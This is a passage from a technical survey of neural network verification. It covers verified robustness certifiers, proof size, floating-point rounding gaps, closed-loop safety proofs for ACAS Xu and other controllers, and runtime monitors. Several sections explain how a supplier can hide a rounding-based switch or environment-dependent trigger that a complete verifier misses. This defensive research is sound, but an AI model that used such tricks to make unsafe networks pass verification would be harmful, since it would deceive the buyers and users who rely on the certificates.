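Another approach is to choose a verification method simple enough to prove correct as a whole. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (James Tobler, Hira Taqdees Syeda and Toby Murray, CAV 2025) presents a verifier of this kind. It uses an upper limit on how much a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. In the small network, each of the two layers of weights stretches distances by a factor of at most √2, and a ReLU never stretches them, so y changes by at most twice the distance between the inputs. At the centre of the input square y is 0, and no input is further from the centre than √2. So y is at most 2√2, about 2.83, which proves y ≤ 3 without any case splits.

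The result holds only if the program never underestimates the stretching factors. If a program put each layer's factor at 1, it would compute an upper bound of about 1.41 for y, although y can reach 2. Tobler and colleagues found that earlier programs could make this mistake because they estimated the factors with a method that approaches the true value from below and may stop too soon. They wrote their own version in Dafny and proved that whenever it certifies an output as robust, the output is robust. Once the program has computed a network's factors, certifying an output takes little more than a comparison. But in an ordinary deep network the product of the factors is usually far too large to prove anything, so developers have to train the network with this method in mind. The proof also relies on Dafny and its SMT solver being correct.

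Singh and colleagues prove something more general, but about mathematics rather than code. Researchers often invent new bounds for ReLUs and other units, and normally prove them sound by hand. With the system ProveSound, they write the bounds in a small language and an SMT solver searches for a violation. For the upper line used above, it would search for numbers l < 0 < u and an input b between them for which ReLU(b) is greater than u(b − l)/(u − l). There are none, so the rule is sound. If someone left out the constant term and wrote u·b/(u − l), the solver could return l = −2, u = 2 and b = 2, where the ReLU gives 2 but the upper bound is 1. A verifier using this faulty rule would produce an invalid proof that y is at most 1 in the small network.

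A rule must be sound in every network, and a solver can't try them all. Even one network can be too large if the solver has to consider every possible connection, since 10,000 neurons have about 100 million. ProveSound instead checks the rule on a symbolic network that represents any part of a real one where the rule could apply. Its results cover networks with any number of layers and millions of parameters in each layer. Proving a rule doesn't slow the verifier, because it only has to be done once. But the proof covers only the rule as written in ProveSound's language. The library α,β-CROWN relies on is a separate, much larger program, and a programmer could still implement a sound rule incorrectly there.

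### The size of the proofs

Certificates for every answer would remove the need to trust that library, but they can be very long. A single input is enough to show that a property is false, but Marabou's proof that a property is true grows with the number of case splits, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that this number could be exponential in the number of neurons. A better format is unlikely to remove this problem entirely, because if every true property of this kind had a proof of length polynomial in the size of the question, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

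Many individual proofs can still be shortened. The 2025 work on abstraction splits the task into two proofs. One establishes the property for a smaller, simplified network, and the other shows that the simplification could not have hidden a counterexample. Proofs can also shorten the search. In the small example network, the contradiction in the branch "h1 inactive" doesn't depend on whether h2 is active. In a large network, a contradiction may depend on only three of the forty cases the verifier has fixed so far. The verifier can then record that those three cannot occur together and skip every other branch that contains all three, much as a SAT solver learns clauses. *PICID* (2025) applies this idea in Marabou. It also writes the proofs in Alethe, a format that SMT solvers already use, so existing programs can check them. If Marabou finds that one of its own certificates is invalid, it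 marks that branch for an outside solver, which may repair the proof or reveal a mistake in the search.

The networks in these experiments are far smaller than the largest ones that verifiers attempt. Isac and colleagues produced their proofs for ACAS Xu networks with about 13,000 parameters each, while VGGNet-16 has roughly 10,000 times as many. VNN-COMP's organisers don't yet ask for certificates with reported proofs, but they describe requiring them as a longer-term goal.

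## Does the proof hold for the network that actually runs?

Even a proof that passes a certified checker describes an idealised network, because most verifiers treat weights, inputs and intermediate results as real numbers, which may have infinitely many digits. A computer keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of almost every operation, so the deployed network computes a slightly different function. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum among the verifiers that ignore this difference.

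### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store non-whole numbers in a floating-point format, as a fixed number of binary digits and a power of two. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Single precision, in which many networks run, keeps 24, or about 7 decimal ones. Just above 2⁵³, which is about 9 × 10¹⁵, double precision has room only for every second whole number. The sum 10¹⁶ + 1 falls between two of these, and the computer rounds it to 10¹⁶. So in double precision

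(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1.

With real numbers, both give 1.

A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products. One program adds them one after another, while another splits them among the cores of a graphics processor and then adds the subtotals. The order depends on the library, the compiler and the processor, and it can change even between runs on the same machine. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a protocol for checking neural network computations, attributes variation in results to the order of sums, to software that merges several operations into one, and to the scheduler that distributes the work.

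Rounding usually has a tiny effect. In the small network from the previous section, single-precision rounding changes the output y by less than a millionth. The maximum of y in exact arithmetic is 2, so rounding cannot break the property y ≤ 3. But a verifier that proves this property over the real numbers doesn't account for rounding, so it would still report the property as proved for a network that violates it only because of rounding.

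### Searching for violations in an ordinary network

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether rounding could break the guarantees of a complete verifier, MIPVerify. They trained two small image classifiers to be robust, one on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and one on colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They did not tamper with the weights. Their search had three steps:

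1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify only just reports it as robust.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted variation of this image on which the correct class has the smallest lead.
3. Change the pixels of that variation at random by about 2 × 10⁻⁷, on a scale from 0 to 1, and keep the changes that shrink the lead, until the network's answer flips.

They tested 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing a network's convolutions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. In 82 of these 320 cases, they found a permitted variation of the image that the running network classified differently, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. They found such variations in 32 of the 64 cases that used the Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, and in 8 to 18 of the 64 cases for each of the other four methods.

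Jia and Rinard deliberately moved each image to the edge of what the verifier would accept, so 82 in 320 is not a failure rate for ordinary use. They also ran CROWN, an incomplete verifier, on the digits. It verified 29 of the 32 original images but none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds left a margin for rounding errors in this case.

Murray asked whether such looseness is enough in general. He tested the verified certifier he had developed with Tobler and Syeda, which uses exact arithmetic to compute an upper bound on how far a network can stretch distances. He still found false certificates for all three networks he tried, but only for changes to the image of between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ in total distance. He then ran an automated attack on every certified test image, using the distances that users care about, from 0.141 to 0.3, and pixels with the usual 256 brightness levels.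 The attack found no violations, which is reassuring but doesn't prove that there are none.

### Networks built to deceive

Someone who chooses the weights can make rounding errors as large as they like. Suppose a supplier adds two units to the small example network, each with a constant output of 30 million, so that the last layer computes

y = h1 + 30,000,000 − 30,000,000 + h2.

In real arithmetic the output is unchanged, and a complete verifier will correctly prove that y ≤ 2.5. In single precision, however, neighbouring numbers around 30 million are 2 apart. If x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.05, then h1 is 1.05, and adding 30 million gives 30,000,002 after rounding. Subtracting 30 million leaves 2, and adding h2, which is 0.95, gives y = 2.95. A computer that added h1 and h2 first would get 2.

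*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of cancellation to exploit rounding inside the verifier. One unit in the paper's network adds a huge number, its negative and 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the right answer, 1. The optimisation software behind MIPVerify adds the terms in a different order and gets 0, so MIPVerify treats the unit as permanently off.

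They used this unit as a switch in a digit classifier. If the top left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image, is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. The verification allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1, which is enough to turn on the switch in any image. An attacker could therefore cause an error on 100% of the test images, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the network without the switch.

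A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, but an attacker can replace it with a chain of smaller weights. A factor of 2⁵⁴ spread over 50 layers needs weights of only about 2. Zombori and colleagues disguised their basic switch this way, and MIPVerify still missed it in at least 92% of trials with each range of settings.

A verifier that computed exactly would have caught this switch, because the misbehaviour also exists in the real-number network. It would not catch the switch in the networks that Attila Szász and colleagues built for *No soundness in the real world* (2025). As Murray describes them, their hidden trigger is a feature of the execution environment, such as the order of summation or the precision of the arithmetic, so the same file can classify correctly on one machine and swap its classes on another.

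Even a careful verifier can miss this, as the sums with 10¹⁶ show. Some verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the real-number result always lies between them. For (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1, such a verifier correctly computes both bounds as 1, but a machine that adds in the other order gets 0, outside those bounds. Testing may also miss the problem if the test bench has a different processor from the vehicle.

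Murray's own certifier failed in a similar way once he altered the weights. He added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the digit network and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. Accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, his attack found a nearby image that the running network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks gave 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. These counts are minimums because the attack may have missed some.

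### Proving a bound on the rounding error

The most direct remedy is to calculate how large the rounding error can be and include it in the proof. Murray's 2026 method does this for certificates based on stretching. Let m be the lead of the winning class that the deployed network computes for an input x. Let ε be the permitted distance from x, and L the most by which the lead can change per unit of distance in exact arithmetic. The original test is m > L·ε. The new one is

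m − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ limits the rounding error in the lead at x, and E₂ limits it at every input within ε of x. The argument has three steps:

1. The exact lead at x is at least m − E₁.
2. The exact lead at any permitted input is therefore at least m − E₁ − L·ε.
3. The lead that the computer calculates there is at least m − E₁ − L·ε − E₂, so if this is positive, the answer cannot change.

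To find E₁ and E₂, the certifier works through the network layer by layer, multiplying the error so far by roughly the layer's stretching factor and adding the layer's own rounding error. For a sum of n products, the main part of that rounding error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For 784 products, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, the limit is about 0.005% of that sum. It holds for any order of addition, so it covers the trick with the 30 million. The certifier must also show that no intermediate result becomes too large for the format.

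With the extra terms, fewer inputs pass. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each network classified correctly and the certifier certified. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in double precision before deployment and used the measured differences to tighten the limits.

| Network's task | Rounding ignored | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
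| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where the inputs are much larger numerically relative to the permitted change, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Network size doesn't explain the exception, because the 62-class character network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network. The additional safety caused no loss in double precision, but in half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits, the method certified no inputs.

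The certifier takes a few milliseconds per input and rejected every false certificate that Murray found. Older tools with the same aim do worse. ERAN's single-precision mode, for example, verified at most 0.02% of the inputs on four of the five image networks. Murray checked his theory in Rocq, but the certifier is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. It handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory does not yet cover merged operations or specialised accelerator chips.

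Another approach is to translate the network into C and use general software verifiers to check that program, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides a benchmark for this. According to Murray, the benchmark's networks have at most 170,000 parameters and the verifiers solve few of its tasks.

### Changing the network or the way it runs

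Developers can also avoid rounding by quantising the network, so that weights and intermediate results are multiples of fixed steps and can be stored as integers. Integer addition gives the same result in every order unless a number overflows. A verifier can then analyse the exact function that runs, provided that it also models how the network rescales and rounds between layers. Jia and Rinard describe a variant for floating-point hardware, in which the program rounds each result to the nearest permitted multiple. If the steps are more than twice as large as any possible error, this rounding removes the error.

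The drawback is that developers have to train a network that works well with coarse numbers, and Jia and Rinard noted that there had been much less research on training and verifying such networks than ordinary ones. Developers also have to quantise the network before verifying it, because quantising changes the weights and a proof about the original network does not cover the quantised version.

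Fixing the order of execution makes results repeatable. Some libraries do this, but at a "non-trivial performance and engineering cost", according to *TAO*. Repeatable results can still be wrong. A computer that always evaluates (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ from left to right gets 0 every time instead of 1. The verifier therefore has to model the chosen order, and its proof then holds only for that implementation. Zombori and colleagues suspect that an attacker could exploit any fixed order.

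Verified compilation would close a different part of the gap. A developer could write a small controller in C and compile it with CompCert, whose proof covers floating-point operations. The compiler then could not silently reorder a sum, but someone would still have to prove that the property holds for the C program with rounding. The developer would also have to do without the fast graphics-processor libraries that most networks use. Cordeiro and colleagues list the link between a verified network and its implementation among those that researchers want but have not established.

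The simplest remedy is to leave a margin, for example by verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 but claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this does not guarantee robustness, because an attacker can make the rounding errors larger than any margin chosen in advance. The margin is sufficient only if someone has proved that this particular network's rounding error is smaller than the margin, as Murray's E₁ and E₂ do.

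### Cooperative and untrusted suppliers

A cooperative supplier wants the controller to be safe and reports truthfully how it will run. Training doesn't normally produce pairs of huge weights that cancel almost perfectly. When Zombori and colleagues randomly changed every weight of the original digit classifier by up to a millionth of its value, the verification result stayed the same for every test image. Rounding in the network is probably a minor risk for a cooperative supplier's controller if it runs in single or double precision and the verified property has some slack.

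Two accidental faults deserve more attention. The first is rounding inside the verifier, which can produce wrong answers. Jia and Rinard cite reports that Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks. A separate program can protect against this by checking the verifier's certificates in exact arithmetic. The second is a change to the network after verification, such as moving it to a cheaper chip with lower precision. The supplier should verify the exact weights and number format that will be deployed, and verify again if either changes.

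An outsider who can manipulate an honest network's inputs is a smaller threat than the 82 violations suggest. The attack needed pixel changes of around 2 × 10⁻⁷, far smaller than the steps of about 0.004 between a camera's 256 brightness levels, so the attacker would have to alter the data after the camera recorded it. Anyone with that access could probably do more damage in other ways.

If the supplier is untrusted, the main concern is deliberate faults, and good test results and a margin are not enough to guard against them. Zombori and colleagues point out that whoever submits a network for verification may also control how it runs afterwards. The buyer should therefore choose the library and the processor, and require either an integer network or a proof that covers rounding for any order of operations the hardware might use.

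Slightly changing all the weights at random is a useful extra precaution. It either disabled the switch that Zombori and colleagues had hidden or, with changes of up to a billionth, let MIPVerify detect it on 98.3% of the test images. But they designed this defence for their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible. Murray's certifier gives a more general warning, because it certified no inputs for the networks with inflated weights. If it certifies none for a buyer's network, the buyer can ask the supplier for one with smaller rounding errors, since it certified many inputs for the original versions of the inflated networks.

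## How is a learned controller proved safe in its control loop?

A proof about a network, even one that accounts for rounding, covers a single calculation of an output from an input. A controller repeats this calculation many times, and each output affects the next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, give an example from aviation. A verifier may prove that a network always commands a turn when another aircraft is approaching from straight ahead. That proof doesn't show that the turn will take the aircraft out of danger in time, or that the network won't change its advice a second later.

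### Reachable sets, invariants and certificates

The state of a system is a list of numbers that, together with the controller's actions and any disturbances, determines what happens next. For an aircraft it might contain the position, speed and heading. Let f(x, u) be the state one time step after x if the controller outputs u, and let π(x) be the controller's output in state x. The next state is then

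g(x) = f(x, π(x)),

as Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. The function g describes the closed loop, which is the controller together with the physical system that it acts on and observes. A proof about π needs only the network's weights. A proof about g also needs f, a mathematical model of the physical system.

Control engineers use four concepts to reason about g:

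- The reachable set after n steps contains every state that the loop can be in after n steps from a given set of initial states. Tools usually compute a somewhat larger set that is easier to describe. If the larger set contains no unsafe state, neither does the real one.
- An invariant set is a set of states that the loop never leaves once it is inside: if x is in the set, so is g(x).
- A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most 0 at every initial state and positive at every unsafe state. In addition, B(g(x)) must be at most 0 whenever B(x) is.
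- A Lyapunov function for a target state x* is a function V with V(x*) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else. In addition, V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x other than x*.

Computing reachable sets step by step guarantees safety for a limited time. An invariant set that contains all the initial states and no unsafe ones guarantees it forever, because a step from inside the set always ends inside it. A barrier certificate is a function B that defines such a set as the states where B is at most 0.

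A Lyapunov function, V, shows that the system settles at its target. V must keep falling as the system runs, like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl. A verifier can normally check this condition only on a bounded region, such as a box, and the state might leave the box even while V is falling. Engineers therefore look for a smaller region, the region of attraction, from which the system is guaranteed to reach the target.

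### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that x is a vehicle's distance in metres from the middle of its lane, positive to the left and negative to the right. The controller outputs u, and w is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. The next state is

x' = x + 0.1u + w.

A simple rule would be u = −x, which moves the vehicle a tenth of the way back to the middle at each step. A trained network only approximates this rule. Suppose a verifier has proved that |u + x| is at most 0.2 whenever |x| is at most 1. The rest of the argument doesn't require looking inside the network:

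1. Call the network's error e, so that u = −x + e. Then x' = 0.9x + 0.1e + w.
2. If |x| is at most 1, the verified property limits |e| to 0.2.
3. So |x'| is at most 0.9 + 0.02 + |w|, or 0.92 + |w|.

If |w| never exceeds 0.08, then |x'| is at most 1. The interval from −1 to 1 is therefore invariant, and B(x) = |x| − 1 is a barrier certificate for staying in it. The argument fails if the wind can be stronger. A network whose error is 0.2 at x = 1 has the verified property, yet a gust of 0.09 would take the vehicle to 1.01. A more accurate network might keep the vehicle within the interval in that gust, but proving this would require a tighter property.

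The limit of 0.08 is an assumption about the wind. Analysing the network or doing the algebra can't establish it, so someone has to measure the wind. If a gust of 0.3 arrives when x is 1, the vehicle may end up at 1.22. The verified property doesn't cover that state, and the network might steer the vehicle further off the road.

Even without wind, the property doesn't show that the vehicle settles in the middle. In that case |x'| is at most 0.9|x| + 0.02, which is smaller than |x| only if |x| is more than 0.2. So |x| meets the Lyapunov condition when the vehicle is more than 0.2 from the middle, but closer in, the network may keep pushing the vehicle from side to side.

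The same example shows why reachable sets are hard to compute over long periods. Suppose the vehicle starts within 0.5 of the middle and |w| is at most 0.08. Using the formula in step 1, the bounds on |x| after one, two and three steps are 0.55, 0.595 and about 0.636. They approach 1 but never reach it. A cruder tool might use only the fact that |u| is at most |x| + 0.2, and not that u normally has the opposite sign to x. Its bounds would be 0.65, 0.815, 0.997 and 1.196, so after four steps it could no longer rule out that the vehicle had left the interval.

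### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, whose networks served as a test for Marabou's proofs, is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or reports "clear of conflict". Its developers calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 MB. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude (nine values). Each has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units.

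*Reluplex* (2017) reports the first attempt to verify ten properties of these networks, using the verifier of the same name. Reluplex proved two properties about another aircraft, the intruder, directly ahead for all 42 networks tested. Another property, that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, failed for 35 of 36 networks. The researchers accepted this because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. Reluplex also timed out on one property and found a counterexample to another, in which a network disagreed with the table. The researchers planned to retrain that network. Ladner and colleagues still used the ten properties for 186 tasks in the 2026 VNN-COMP.

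Bak and Tran studied whether aircraft that follow the advice collide. They chose assumptions that favour the system: perfect sensors, ideal turns that start at once, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They counted it as a collision if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, and they checked for this once a second. Their method works backwards:

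1. Round the state before passing it to the networks, at first to 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. This leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can simply run the networks on them.
2. Divide all the possible collisions into small sets of states. There were 1,267,200 of these.
3. For each set, calculate which states could lead to it one second earlier, and keep those in which the networks would give the necessary advice.
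4. Repeat step 3 until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 km) apart, where an encounter begins. In the second case, replay the encounter with the original networks and no rounding.

The search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the original networks also caused a collision. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network. Such collisions are compatible with all the properties that Reluplex proved.

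Random simulation is a weaker test than the backward search. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters and found an average of 17 collisions per batch when both aircraft were at the same altitude, and an average of one in about 14 batches when they started at different altitudes. In 150 million simulations at equal altitude, no colliding aircraft that was following the advice flew faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision in which that aircraft flew at 882 feet per second.

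Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which they could prove safety, and succeeded for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second after checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than airliners cruise. The proof also covers only the system with rounded inputs, so a developer relying on it would have to install the rounding in the aircraft. The original networks caused a collision at 964 feet per second, just below the speed range covered by the proof.

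These results are for early prototype networks and don't show that the table has the same faults. Some of the faults look easy to fix. In one case, a slow aircraft began its turn too late, and a longer operating range might have prevented the collision.

### From a control proof to a network property

One can derive the network properties that matter from a proof about the whole system, rather than guess them. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) do this in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, using differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for programs that interact with physical motion. Their running example is a car that follows another at a distance p and is closing the gap at speed v.

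In its simplest form, the argument starts from the braking distance. A car that can brake with strength B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop closing the gap, so it is safe as long as p is greater than this. A safe controller may always brake fully, and it may choose any other acceleration if p will still exceed the braking distance at its next decision, at most T seconds later. A description of all the permitted actions is called a control envelope. With KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for dL, people can prove that a car whose controller stays within the envelope never hits the one in front, however long the journey and whichever permitted actions it chooses.

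The remaining step is to prove that the network chooses only permitted actions in every state of the invariant set. This property concerns a single run of the network, so a neural network verifier can check it. The tool ModelPlex derives the exact formula to check from the dL proof. Teuber and colleagues prove that if the network satisfies this formula throughout the invariant set, the envelope's guarantee for unlimited time also holds for the network.

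The formula contains v², and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore replace each curve with straight segments, chosen so that no real violation is missed, and pass the resulting linear queries to an ordinary verifier. They then recheck each apparent counterexample against the exact formula. Their method produced about 19,000 queries for their aircraft problem, where a simple expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion.

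The aircraft problem involved a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. Its networks have six hidden layers of 45 units. Teuber and colleagues considered intruders in level flight, 6 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. They left out "clear of conflict" advice and analysed eight networks, one for each remaining type of previous advice. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were proved safe in about 21 and 17 minutes. The other six were unsafe. In one case, the system advised a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute and then an equally fast descent, which led to a near collision six seconds later. Even the two safe networks had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending.

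They also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It did very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because of gusts that were possible but unlikely. A test with typical weather would probably have missed this.

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, divide the work in the same way for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. Their argument runs as follows:

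1. Let c be the concentration when a dose is due. Doses are far enough apart that earlier ones have passed their peak, so their contribution can only fall.
2. The new dose adds at most its own peak.
3. If c plus that peak is within the safe limit, the concentration stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

For a given patient, the peak is a constant multiplied by the dose, so the condition in step 3 is linear in the network's output and Marabou can check it. Sirman and colleagues prove the rest in Rocq, for any number of doses. Vehicle, a specification language, generates both the Marabou queries and the Rocq statement from a single specification, which helps keep them consistent.

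Rocq takes Marabou's answer as an axiom, so Marabou is part of the trusted computing base. The simplified patient model treats the body as a single container and assumes the patient swallows the dose, but hospitals normally give vancomycin for severe infections into a vein because the gut absorbs very little of it. The theorem rules out only overdoses, so a controller that never gave any vancomycin would satisfy it.

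### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify closed loops. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 problems with neural controllers. The controllers had at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs, making them far smaller than the largest image classifiers in VNN-COMP. The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof in five cases.

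| Task and period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car, 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Steering a robot round an obstacle, 6 s | 6.9 min | 2.2 min | No proof | Not reported |
| The same, with a network trained for robustness, 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |
| Bringing a quadrotor to a set height, 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | No proof | Not reported |
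| Docking a spacecraft, 40 s | No proof | Not reported | No proof | Not reported |

The proofs cover only short periods and narrow ranges of initial states. In the car problem, the following car's initial speed varies by only 0.2 metres per second. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only with the range of each starting position and speed cut to a hundredth of its original width. In the docking problem, the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target. Simulations suggest that the controller obeys this limit, but CORA's computed reachable set grew too large to be useful. The results hardly changed from 2025, except that the tools ran faster.

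In the robot problem, training the second network on whole sets of states instead of single states allowed CORA to verify it about 180 times as fast as the first.

Some answers depended on details of the model. For one initial climb rate in a collision-avoidance problem, two tools proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always responds to advice with medium acceleration, but found a collision if the pilot responds with the worst acceleration that the advice allows. In a pendulum problem, three tools proved that a controller that acts 20 times a second meets its specification. Immrax analyzed a different loop, in which the controller acts continuously, and found a violation, so both answers can be correct.

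For guarantees without a time limit, researchers often train a second network to serve as the Lyapunov function or barrier certificate. A verifier searches for a state where one of the conditions fails, and the researchers add that state to the training data and repeat until it finds none. The guarantee depends on the final check, so nobody has to trust the training. Li and colleagues combine the physical model, the controller and the function V into one calculation and pass it to α,β-CROWN. The verifier computes bounds on V(g(x)) − V(x) over a box of states and splits the box if they are too loose. Close to the target, both terms approach zero, so the check needs a small tolerance there.

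Splitting works best with few state variables. Cutting each variable's range into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for two variables but a trillion for the quadrotor's twelve. A verifier doesn't have to split everywhere, but this growth is why results for pendulums don't automatically extend to aircraft. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues wrote that comparable work on proofs for unlimited time had not handled networks with more than 30 units. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* presents graphics processors as the way past such limits, while *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) still criticizes most methods for learned barrier certificates for relying heavily on SMT solvers, which handle deep networks poorly. It adds that most of these methods assume complete knowledge of the physical system.

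Many certificates are also valid only if the controller receives the exact state. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) also certifies controllers that receive only sensor outputs. This makes verification harder. As *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) explains, a second network then has to estimate the state, and the verifier has to consider every possible estimation error as well as every possible state, which doubles the number of variables.

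### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a simple component that checks the controller during operation and overrides it when a condition fails. An early design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has an advanced controller, which normally runs the system, and a simple one that engineers have shown to be safe. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the set of states from which that controller can keep it safe.

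In the lane example, a monitor could accept the network's output only if |x + 0.1u| is at most 0.92, and otherwise replace it with u = −x. The replacement gives |x + 0.1u| = 0.9|x|, which is at most 0.9. Either way, |x'| is at most 0.92 + |w|, so the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant for winds up to 0.08, whatever the network outputs. The network therefore doesn't need to be verified and can be any size.

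ModelPlex can produce such monitors from a dL proof. During operation, a monitor checks the current state against the same kind of formula that Teuber and colleagues check in advance for every state. Checking one state takes far less computation. But a proof in advance shows that the network will never need correcting, whereas a monitor may have to intervene when there is little time to act. If it rejects a collision-avoidance network's advice six seconds before a crash, something else must supply better advice at once.

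A monitor leaves several assumptions in place:

- The disturbance stays within its limit.
- The fallback action is available and safe. Full braking is safe in the car example because the model contains no car behind.
- The monitor's own code is correct and runs in time.
- The measured state is close enough to the real one.

The last assumption uses up part of the safety margin. If the sensor reports x + d instead of x, the monitor guarantees only that |x + 0.1u| is at most 0.92 + |d|, so the sensor error and the wind together must not exceed 0.08. With a sensor error of 0.05, the vehicle can tolerate gusts of only 0.03.

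ModelPlex can also generate a monitor that compares the measured motion with what the model permits. In the lane example, the monitor could detect a gust above 0.08, but only after the gust had moved the vehicle. By then the proof no longer applies, and the fallback may not be enough.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) examines a related design for aircraft networks. A check module first looks for the current situation among stored parts of the original table. If it finds a match, it returns the table's advice. Otherwise, it runs the network. This design can correct the network's departures from the table but not bad advice in the table itself, so the table still needs a closed-loop analysis.

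### Steering by camera

So far the state has been a short list of numbers that a sensor could supply. An aircraft that taxis by camera must use an image to work out its heading and its distance from the runway's centreline. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) studies a closed loop for aircraft taxiing in which the controller acts continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Some of the verification questions this raised were difficult for the best network verifiers of the time. A more basic difficulty is stating what the network should do with an image.

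The output property is easy to write down, for example that the estimated distance from the centreline is within half a metre of the true distance. The input set should contain every image the camera could record from each position. Nobody has a formula for that set, which would have to cover low sun, wet tarmac, worn paint and the shadow of a passing aircraft. Proving robustness to small changes in an image is not enough, because a shadow can greatly change thousands of pixels.

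In 2021 Sydney Katz and her colleagues proposed replacing the camera with another neural network. They trained a generator that produces a runway image from the aircraft's position, its heading and a few extra numbers that represent other variation. Connecting the generator to the controller gives one network whose only inputs are these values. Each value has a definite range, so a verifier can analyse the combined network and the closed-loop methods apply. VNN-COMP has a benchmark built the same way, in which a generator feeds images of handwritten digits to a classifier.

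The resulting theorem covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator was trained only on photographs from dry days, it may never produce an image of a puddle, and the proof would not apply on a wet runway. Engineers have to test whether the generator covers enough real conditions, and the result will be a statistical estimate.

A simpler approach is to assume a limit on the error of the image reading, prove the loop safe under that assumption, and test how often the limit holds. If tests show that the error exceeds the limit in one image out of 10,000, then at ten images a second this would happen about once every 17 minutes on average. The danger depends on how long such errors last, which the rate per image doesn't measure. A single bad reading might do no harm, since the next image corrects it a tenth of a second later, but a shadow that confuses the network in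 one image will probably still be there in the next.

A runtime monitor that relies on the same camera as the controller will be wrong at the same moments. To catch these errors, it needs another source for the aircraft's position, such as satellite navigation. The safety argument then depends on how accurate that source is and whether it can fail at the same time as the camera.

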